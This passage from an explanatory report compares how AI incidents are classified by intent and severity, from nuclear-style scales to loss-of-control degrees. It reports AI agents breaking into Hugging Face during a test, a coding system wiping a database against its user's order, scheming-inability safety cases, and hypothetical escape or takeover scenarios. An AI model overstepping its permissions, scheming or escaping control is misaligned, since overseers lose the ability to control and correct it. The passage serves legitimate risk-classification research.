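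| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Terrorists create an AI system to attack people |
| (The same question, answered yes) | 6. State weaponization | A government uses AI in a civil war |

Only the flash crash is a real event. It erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell put the question about a unified group first because interacting systems built for different purposes may have no single "creator's intent" to examine. The next two questions concern what the creators foresaw, and only the fourth concerns what they wanted.

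The classification of Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar depends on the third question. The company built the ranking software and expected it to have a major impact. The episode is "worse than expected" if its leaders did not expect a substantial risk, and "wilful indifference" if they did, since no public evidence shows that they wanted anyone to be harmed. David Madden's warning had reached some employees but probably not others, and the scheme has no rule for deciding whose expectation counts as the company's. Outside investigators may not be able to establish what the leaders expected. In the story behind the fourth example, an external audit finds no fault with a company because its system is too opaque to analyse.

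A second problem is that the questions are about a system's creators, but the deployer may be the one who does the most serious wrong. Suppose the operator of the water plant bought the agent from a developer and used it to murder 60 people. The developer expected no serious harm, so a coder who follows the questions literally will classify the case as "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", as if the operator had made an honest mistake. Counting anyone who adapts a system for harm as one of its creators would help in some cases, but not in this one, because the operator only gave the agent an instruction.

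The Minab strike has the opposite problem. The creators of a targeting system intend it to help harm the enemy. Palantir is a private company, but it supplied Maven for the military's use, so a coder would probably classify the strike as state weaponization if about 150 deaths count as societal harm. The label would be the same if the missiles had hit the naval base next door. The fourth question is only whether the creators meant to harm anyone, so the answer does not show whether anybody meant to harm the people who died.

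### Who meant to kill

Critch later developed a narrower scheme with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies imagined events in which all or almost all humans die. An event is unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. The taxonomy groups the rest by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. An event that fits several of these categories goes into the first one that matches, in that order. If a government and its AI system both set out to kill, for example, the event counts as intended by a state, and the classification does not record the AI system's intent.

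In the paper's example of an unintentional event, robots gain legal rights and take over most of the economy and politics. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, food runs short and most of the remaining humans starve. Many people accept the process as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress, but nobody aims to kill. Critch and Tsimerman's sense of "intentional" therefore excludes deaths that people foresee but do not aim at, which makes it narrower than the English rule on oblique intent.

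The boundary is unclear even within the paper's own stories. In the unintentional scenario, machines take the land people need, and while people are starving, machines also kill violent protesters "as pests", which looks deliberate. In the scenario for intent by AI, machines kill the survivors of a war by harvesting all living things, including humans, for fuel and building materials. Neither story requires the machines to want the deaths for their own sake, yet the two fall at opposite ends of the scheme.

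If someone means to kill at least some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the killing also counts as intentional, even if nobody wanted that many deaths. A footnote justifies this by analogy with transferred intent, a doctrine in homicide law. In the standard case, a man shoots at an enemy, misses and kills a bystander, and the law treats him as having intended the bystander's death. According to the footnote, if one intentional murder also causes a mass killing as collateral damage, all the deaths count as murder.

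The scenario for intent by states depends heavily on this rule. Countries trade less, prepare for war and hand control of their border drones to AI systems. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write "red lines" into the drones' instructions, and a fleet attacks automatically when the other side crosses one. Each counterattack crosses another line and triggers another response. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it technically difficult and politically embarrassing to do so, and the conflict grows into a world war that kills almost everyone.

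No leader in this story intends to start a world war. Even an intent to kill a few people is debatable, because governments promote drone warfare as a way to spare human lives. But a leader who programs a fleet to attack intruders has a conditional intention, which criminal law usually treats as intent. For example, a robber who means to shoot if his victim resists intends to kill, even if he hopes he won't have to shoot.

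It is harder to extend that intention from the first border clash to the deaths of almost everyone on Earth. Transferred intent still requires a sufficiently direct causal link, which was missing when the falling piano killed the man who had run from a gunman. Here the link runs through automated responses that many governments set up separately. Soldiers can also lawfully kill enemy soldiers in war, so the first killings may not be murders from which intent could transfer.

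The label "intended by states" correctly identifies who could have prevented the war, since only governments could have required a human decision before each new attack. But it is misleading about what those governments wanted. The precautions that would have helped, such as a reliable way to halt the drones, are also ones an engineer would recommend to prevent an accident.

The paper does not apply the same rule to smaller episodes, where it would have odd results. The children's deaths in the Minab strike would count as intentional if the planners wanted to kill an Iranian commander they believed to be at the site, as the UN mission's account suggests. They would not if the planners wanted only to destroy an old facility on a target list, because there would be no intent to kill that could transfer to the children.

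### Coding risks and failures

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of AI risks that researchers at MIT built from existing classifications. They code each entry by entity, intent and timing. The entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. A risk is intentional if it arises from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Timing records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each of the three has an "other" class for unclear cases. The taxonomy does not record how severe the harm would be.

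The repository's edition covering documents added up to March 2025 contains 1,612 risks from 65 sources. Of these, 34 per cent are classed as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and 31 per cent as "other". The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it, so the "other" risks are those whose sources did not make clear whether anyone would intend the harm. These shares reflect what researchers write about and cannot show how often people or machines cause harm on purpose. They may also have changed, because the repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*).

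Because entity and intent are separate categories, a coder can record that an AI system caused harm intentionally without deciding whether it has a mind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal and expected to get in, so the intrusion would count as an intentional act by an AI system. The Minab strike is harder to code. MIT's public page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists humans as the cause of a risk if it is due to "a decision or action made by humans". At Minab, people entered the old label, Maven reportedly produced the recommendation and people approved the strike. A coder could choose "human" because people made the final decision, or "other" because both contributed.

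Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) designed the scheme in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* to cover both past and future failures. They grade each failure by agency, the degree of human intention behind it.

- An accidental failure is one that nobody foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen, such as the crash of a Tesla that had asked its driver to intervene.
- A negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could have, such as a factory robot that impaled a worker on ten spikes.
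- In an intentional failure, somebody caused the result deliberately but without malice, and perhaps expected a milder effect. The paper's examples include Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre. It works as designed, but the paper counts it as a failure because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful.
- In a malicious failure, somebody set out to do harm, as when hackers made rental scooters display obscene messages.

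A separate grade shows how hard the failure would have been to prevent, from "trivially preventable" to "unpreventable". The two grades can vary independently. For example, the robot accident and the censorship were both trivially preventable, but the accident was negligent and the censorship was intentional.

Scott and Yampolskiy warn that their terms are unconnected to legal definitions, which readers could easily miss. Under the Model Penal Code, negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, whereas in their scheme a failure is negligent if somebody could have foreseen it. They call Uber's fatal crash in Arizona negligent, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They also admit to "subjective variability" in their grades for agency and preventability.

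### Where recklessness goes

To show how the schemes differ, the table applies each one's definitions to the water-plant example for the operator's five possible states of mind. In all five cases, the operator created the agent and enough people died for each scheme to apply.

| Operator's state of mind | Critch and Russell | Critch and Tsimerman | Slattery and colleagues | Scott and Yampolskiy |
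|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal or state weaponization | Intentional | Intentional | Malicious |
| Knowledge | Wilful indifference | Unintentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Recklessness | Wilful indifference | Unintentional | Unclear | Intentional, by elimination |
| Negligence | Bigger or worse than expected | Unintentional | Unintentional | Negligent |
| No fault | Bigger or worse than expected | Unintentional | Unintentional | Accidental |

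All four schemes put killing on purpose in their gravest class or call it intentional, and none classifies an operator without fault as having intended the deaths. They differ on how they classify an operator who knew that people would almost certainly die, and differ even more on one who read the engineer's warning and went ahead.

The reckless operator thought the deaths were possible but did not expect them, so it is unclear whether they were "an expected outcome" under the MIT definition. Scott and Yampolskiy reserve "accidental" and "negligent" for failures that nobody foresaw and "malicious" for people who want to do harm. The remaining label, "intentional", overstates the operator's intent. Scott and Yampolskiy may not apply their definitions this strictly, however. They write that the Uber car dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many false alarms had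 made the ride jerky. If Uber's staff knew that they were trading safety for comfort, the company was closer to recklessness than to negligence.

Critch and Russell come closest to treating recklessness as a separate category. In their scheme, someone who expects a substantial risk and accepts it for profit is wilfully indifferent, whether or not the harm is certain. An executive who took a one-in-ten chance of killing people therefore gets the same label as one who knew they would die. The older division into misuse and accident doesn't classify recklessness well either. "Misuse" seems wrong because the reckless operator used the agent for the job it was sold to do, but "accident" leaves out the fact that the operator was warned.

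### Several parties with different aims

Two of the schemes classify the 2010 flash crash differently. Critch and Russell classify it as diffusion of responsibility, because many companies' algorithms contributed and no one company was to blame. Scott and Yampolskiy grade it as both accidental and malicious. In their account, the trading programs were not ready for a large volume of strategically placed trades, and those trades were a form of malice carried out by computer. Using both grades allows for the possibility that somebody may have acted in bad faith while most of the companies did not, but it does not identify who acted badly or how much that contributed to the crash.

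In Myanmar, the army and Facebook had different aims. A coder following Critch and Russell would examine the company and might classify its conduct as wilful indifference. A coder applying Critch and Tsimerman's first-match rule to the same killings would classify them as intended by a state. Both answers are defensible because they describe the conduct of different parties, but a database that records only one will mislead anyone interested in the other party.

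The Hugging Face intrusion poses the same problem without a human wrongdoer, since OpenAI wanted only to test its agents. The agents' act is intentional under the MIT taxonomy, but a scheme based on the creators' expectations would probably classify the intrusion as "worse than expected". Separate entries for the company and the agents would record the intent of each.

### Coding from news reports

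Most people who classify AI incidents have only public reports to work from. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and matched 1,901 of them to the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their main finding is that half of the matched incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after the incident. More useful here are their coding instructions, which avoid most questions about anyone's state of mind.

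A coder first writes down the system's intended purpose, as presented by the provider (the company that supplies it). The coder then decides whether the use that led to the harm fitted that purpose or was misuse and, if it was misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party misused the system. Harm from errors, bias or bad design still counts as within purpose. Coders choose "unclear" only when the reports do not show how people used the system. The EU's AI Act also has a category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but under the instructions, coders do not judge foreseeability because it is "a legal question".

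At the water plant, the coder would not need to know whether the operator had read the engineer's warning. The agent controlled the chlorine and cut costs, as its provider had intended, so the deaths arose within its purpose whether the operator was reckless, negligent or blameless. The murderous operator gave the agent the same instruction, so his case would get the same label unless reporters uncovered his plan. The question is easier to answer because the answer contains less information, and in this example the coder could not use it to distinguish a murder from an unlucky accident.

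In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the incident as negligent and preventable with some difficulty, which required them to judge what somebody at Amazon could have foreseen. Allmendinger and colleagues classify it under "lack of capability or robustness", which requires knowing only that the machine failed.

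Intent matters again when coders choose the type of risk. Under a rule called "who drove it", they put deliberate use of AI to harm someone under malicious actors and misuse, and a system that fails by itself under misinformation or system failures. The malicious category contains 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43 per cent. In 1,706 of these, the coders could not name any organisation that had provided or deployed the system. They could still tell that somebody meant harm because many such acts, like cloning a relative's voice to ask for money, are clearly deliberate. Intent is not evident when someone dies after a change in a chlorine dose, because the change could have been accidental or deliberate.

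Language models did most of the coding and had to support each label with a quotation from the reports. The main coder was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded a tenth of the incidents independently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.66 to 0.84 for who had used the system. Models from the same company may make the same mistakes, although a check of 100 incidents against a human coder gave a kappa of 0.92 across the labels.

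A fabricated political video or image counts as disinformation if the reports identify a campaign, a network, a state or a named political group behind it. A single fake with no identified author goes under false or misleading information, which the instructions define as content that misled people "without a person intending to deceive". Whoever made the fake probably did intend to deceive, but it is classed with honest errors because evidence is lacking. The NHS code for an "event of undetermined intent" avoids this mistake by giving unresolved deaths their own class.

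## Which frameworks rate severity without intent?

Someone classifying an incident can count the deaths from a lowered chlorine dose without knowing why the operator lowered it. The best-known severity scale for accidents with a complex technology comes from the nuclear industry.

### The nuclear event scale

Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency led development of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Governments use it to tell the public quickly how serious an event is. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The scale puts a single death from radiation at level 4, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island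 at level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at level 7.

Assessors rate an event against three criteria and use the highest rating. The first is the event's effect on people and the environment. The second, which applies only to large facilities, is its effect on the barriers and controls that contain radiation. A reactor core that melts inside an intact containment building can therefore get a high rating even if no radiation reaches anyone outside. The third is the event's effect on "defence in depth", the overlapping safety measures that should stop one failure from becoming an accident. An event that harms nobody can reach level 3 if enough of these measures fail.

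For large releases, the manual bases the rating on the amount of radioactive material that escaped rather than the doses people received. A good evacuation keeps doses low, so a rating based on doses would make a major accident look minor.

Assessors can add a level for poor procedures or a weak safety culture, but none of the criteria requires them to decide who was at fault or what anyone knew. Intent still matters in one respect, because the manual excludes malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation. Someone must therefore decide that an event was not an attack before rating it. If the water plant had been a reactor, assessors would rate the negligent operator's accident but not the murderous operator's attack. The manual also excludes military uses, so an AI scale with the same exclusions would leave out the Minab strike and every case of deliberate misuse.

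INES suits the early hours of an episode because governments can issue a provisional rating and correct it later. But the IAEA's public summary of the scale, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, warns against using ratings to trigger an emergency response or to compare the safety of facilities or countries. Participation is voluntary, and each country rates its own events.

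The main criticism is that level 7, the top of the scale, has no upper limit. It begins at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. Planète Énergies' *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, an encyclopaedia entry, lists both Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster as level 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactivity.

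The geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended alternative in *Physics Today* in 2011. He calculated an accident's magnitude as *M* = log₁₀(20*R*), where *R* is the release into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent. Commonly cited estimates put *R* at about 5.2 million for Chernobyl and 900,000 for Fukushima, which gives magnitudes of 8.0 and 7.3. A release ten times as large as Chernobyl's would have a magnitude of 9.0. The formula separates the worst accidents better than INES does, but it can't rate near misses in which nothing is released.

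### The OECD's terms

For AI, the OECD has proposed ordered terms instead of numbered levels. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases them on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

| Term | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
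| AI incident | An event that directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
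| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

Each definition requires the event to involve the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. "Use" includes both intentional and unintentional misuse, so the water-plant operator caused a serious AI incident in all five versions of the case. A hazard differs from an incident because the harm has not happened, but a near miss that could have killed thousands may still deserve more attention than an incident that damaged a car.

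Whether the 60 deaths also count as a disaster depends on the city's ability to cope, and a large city with good hospitals might manage. Walkerton was a small town, so its outbreak would probably have qualified if an AI system had been involved. This test makes sense for relief agencies, which have to know where people need outside help. It is less useful for comparing AI systems, because the same failure can be a disaster in one place and only a serious incident in another.

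The terms are also coarse. One death is enough for a serious incident, and the next class up is a disaster, so thousands of deaths in a country that copes well could fall in the same class as a single death. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. The OECD's article on the definitions, *Name it to tame it*, lists other features of harm that a full account should capture, such as whether it is reversible and whether it could happen again, but the five terms make little use of them.

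### The MIT tracker

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT has finer levels. It builds on the CSET harm framework, which Hoffmann and Frase developed while annotating about 100 incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss and property damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more about intangible harm. For example, reasonable people could differ over whether anyone was harmed when an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball.

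Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later work, and the tracker includes it. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 categories of harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

MIT FutureTech, the group that publishes the tracker, used a closely related rubric in a survey of experts. The table below gives that rubric's anchors for physical harm, though the tracker's wording may differ in places. The last column applies the anchors to episodes from earlier sections, assuming the AI system's part in each was large enough to count.

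| Level | Physical harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | The bear repellent at Amazon's warehouse, with 24 workers in hospital |
| 3. Substantial | Small-scale casualties (1–99) | The water plant, with 60 deaths |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties to large-scale loss of life (up to 1 million) | Minab, with more than 150 deaths; northern Rakhine, with about 10,000 |
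| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | None |

Data from the tracker fit these anchors. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces a few rows. One incident that injured warehouse workers in 2018, apparently the Amazon case, is rated 2 for direct physical harm. Another, which involved airline passengers and crew, is rated 4. It appears to be the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people.

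The levels vary greatly in width. Level 3 runs from one casualty to 99, while level 4 runs from 100 to a million. Minab and Rakhine therefore get the same rating, although about 60 times as many people died in Rakhine. "Casualties" is also ambiguous, because it often includes the injured. Walkerton would be at level 3 if only its seven deaths counted, but at level 4 if the 2,300 people who fell sick were included.

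Language models assign the tracker's ratings. The company Arcola AI built and runs the software, which assesses the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on voluntary submissions. MIT says the ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it gives no figure, and the supporting article has not been published yet.

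Two experts may not agree very well on how severe an incident is. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete. A model that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other could still be wrong about many incidents. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

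Giudici and colleagues used an export of the tracker dated 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of the original ten categories. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated level 1 and 10 were rated level 5. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the high count does not mean that most incidents were trivial.

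The ten incidents at the top are harder to explain. In the survey's rubric, a catastrophic financial loss starts at $100 billion, and very few events involving AI could plausibly have cost that much. The tracker may use a lower cut-off. The models may also have counted temporary losses, such as the trillion dollars lost in the 2010 flash crash, or made mistakes.

### A survey of 272 experts

Severity scales can also describe harm that has not happened yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

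The study covered 24 types of AI risk, and each expert rated only the types they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely each was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the five risks with the highest mean severity.

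| Risk | Business as usual | With practical mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, it was at least 5 per cent for all 24 and stayed above 10 per cent for five, including environmental harm and inequality.

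The first two rows differ mainly in intent. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, that could cause mass harm through misuse, an AI system's own goals or an accident. The experts gave both almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe.

A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The 21.5 per cent therefore covers all three types of harm, not just a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues do not report how much of it came from each.

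The first two of those anchors are far from equivalent. If a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $100 billion, each death is equivalent to $100,000. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to at least $10 trillion. An expert who judges severity by financial loss could therefore give the top rating to an event about a hundredth as severe as an expert who judges by deaths would require. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent. They raised the financial anchor from $10 billion during testing because some risks already cost more than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

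The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the study did not ask about them jointly. The results are better evidence of which risks specialists fear most than of how likely a catastrophe is.

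### Why averages mislead

Saeri and colleagues also report each risk's mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition both score 3.49, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were considerably more likely to end in catastrophe. The two look equal because a mean treats every step between levels as the same size.

The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms by severity but doesn't measure the distance between levels. For physical harm, the step from level 2 to level 3 can be a single death, while the step from level 4 to level 5 can be hundreds of thousands.

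Suppose that two AI systems are each involved in four incidents.

| | Levels for physical harm | Mean level | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | More than 1 million |
| System B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | At most 396 |

System B looks worse when the two are compared by their means, but this result depends on the number assigned to each level. If level 5 were numbered 100, the levels would stay in the same order, but system A's mean would rise to 25.75 and system B's would still be 3.

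A formula shows where the problem comes from. Let *sₖ* be the number attached to level *k*, and let *Pₖ* be the share of incidents at level *k* or above. Then

mean = *s₁* + (*s₂* − *s₁*)*P₂* + (*s₃* − *s₂*)*P₃* + (*s₄* − *s₃*)*P₄* + (*s₅* − *s₄*)*P₅*

An ordinal scale ranks severity levels but does not give the distances between them. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 sets every distance to 1. If one system had a larger share of its incidents at or above every level, its mean severity would be higher whatever the distances were. But system A has the larger share at levels 4 and 5, while system B has the larger share at 2 or above and at 3 or above, so which system has the higher mean depends on the distances chosen. The order of the levels cannot settle which record is worse, so someone has to look at the deaths in each record.

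Averaging INES levels can mislead, even though each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The average of a level 1 event and a level 7 event is 4, although the level 7 event accounts for almost all the harm.

### Lorenz zonoids

Vei and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a score that uses only the order of the levels. They plot the cumulative share of incidents against each level's rank and measure the area under the curve. But ranks are evenly spaced too. Vei and colleagues say that, for ordered data, their score is a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks, so it would also put system B above system A.

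The September 2026 paper by Giudici and colleagues takes a different approach, based on a tool from the study of inequality. A Lorenz curve shows how unevenly people share one thing, such as income, and a Lorenz zonoid extends it to several things at once. The calculation works as follows:

1. For one category of harm, count the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. This gives a table with five rows and three columns.
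2. Take every possible group of levels, such as level 1 alone or levels 2 and 5 together. For each group, record what fraction of the five levels it contains and what share of the incidents in each column.
3. Plot these results as points and draw the smallest solid shape, without dents, that contains them all. This shape is the zonoid.
4. Summarise how concentrated the incidents are with a Gini index, the kind of number economists use for inequality of income.

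If every level held a fifth of the incidents, the points would lie on a straight line and the index would be zero. The index rises as the incidents become more concentrated in a few levels.

The index measures how concentrated the ratings are, regardless of whether the incidents were harmless or catastrophic. It doesn't use the numbers 1 to 5 in the calculation, so it makes no assumption about the distance between levels. Unfortunately, it also ignores their order. In a simplified version with one column and ten incidents, the index is 0.68 if eight incidents are at level 1, one is at level 2 and one is at level 3. It is also 0.68 if eight are at level 5, one is at level 4 and one is at level 3.

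This affects the paper's main result. Environmental harm has the highest index of the ten categories, 0.4612, and Giudici and colleagues suggest that the leading categories may warrant closer examination. If every incident had the same rating in all three columns, the index would be 0.462, so almost all the environmental ratings must be at one level. That level is evidently the lowest, because environmental harm has the lowest direct severity on the earlier score. Environmental harm ranks first because the tracker contains hardly any AI incidents that damaged the environment.

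Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater absolute severity, and they recommend using it alongside other measures. A simpler solution is to publish how many incidents fall at or above each severity level. These counts preserve the order of the levels without assuming anything about the distances between them.

### Deaths, data leaks and lost jobs

Another objection is that the scales put very different harms on the same level. In MIT FutureTech's rubric, level 4 includes a leak of identifiable data about more than a million people, an event that kills 900,000, and an authoritarian takeover. Few people would consider these equally bad. The usual defence is that a scale limited to deaths and money would ignore harms to privacy, rights and democracy. That is a good reason to rate those harms, but not to compare a 4 for privacy with a 4 for deaths.

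There is also no agreed way to combine ratings from different categories. The deaths at the water plant are level 3 for physical harm, and the failure of the water supply might be level 3 for damage to infrastructure. The survey's instructions, like those for INES, were to use the highest level. Under that rule, an episode at level 3 in ten categories ranks no higher than one at level 3 in a single category. Adding the ratings would be worse, because it would treat them as measured quantities and could count the same harm twice, for example as a death and as the family's lost income. The tracker avoids the problem by keeping the categories separate, so it has no overall ranking.

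Harm that builds up gradually is harder still to rate. MIT notes that the tracker covers individual incidents and therefore misses diffuse harms such as job losses. It would miss much of Facebook's part in Myanmar for the same reason. Each rumour the software promoted may have done little measurable harm, so the total would appear only if someone first grouped the posts into one incident. Many of the posts might never have reached the database. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99 per cent of its reports were in English in March 2023.

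### When "severe harm" has no definition

Some AI developers refer to severe harm without a scale for measuring it. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers examined this claim and found that the company had not defined "severe harm". In earlier work, Google DeepMind had described severe harm as consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify.

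Leaving the decision to society is reasonable in principle but makes the claim impossible to test. A model that could not kill a million people might still be able to kill 500. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of a loss of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The 60 deaths at the water plant would fall below it, although the OECD's definition of a serious incident requires only one death. Laws on advanced AI set other thresholds.

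The reviewers did not apply their own threshold consistently. Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes, which is less than half the reviewers' threshold.

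## How are escalation and loss of control graded?

If an AI agent locks a water plant's staff out of the chlorine controls but has not yet hurt anyone, a scale based on deaths or damage gives the incident the lowest rating. Researchers have built other scales for such situations. Some measure how far people have lost control of AI systems, some rate a single action by one system, and others determine whether to escalate an incident to a higher authority.

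### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, limit or stop what an AI system does, but experts disagree about how serious the situation must be to qualify. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the wiped database.

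*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into three degrees. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to stop. The wiped database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it.
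- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Only Bounded and Strict events count as loss of control in their terminology, though a Deviation may be an early warning of something worse.

The degree depends on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting the process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway through, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

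Stix and colleagues took the cut-off between Deviation and Bounded loss of control from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided in 2011 which events were serious enough to matter nationally. The assessment set the cut-off at $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. They chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The upper boundary is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. They found no accepted number for this, so the boundary's position on their graph is only illustrative.

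To see what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios. They kept the 12 that were specific enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The story mentions "billions of dollars" | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Treatment costs if anxiety disorders rose by one percentage point among US adults | Bounded |
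| AI systems running power grids cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 5–15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months | Bounded |
| A military AI system sets off a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Two estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan | Bounded |
| A security system paralyses hospitals, ports and government | $13.3 trillion | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | Bounded |
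| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | Two estimates of the cost of Covid-19 | Bounded |
| People have to shut down a web of automated production | $16.7 trillion | The fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 | Bounded |
| A pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death | Bounded |
| Humanity becomes extinct (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of the world's total wealth and an earlier estimate of the cost of extinction | Strict |

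The costs vary so widely that Stix and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

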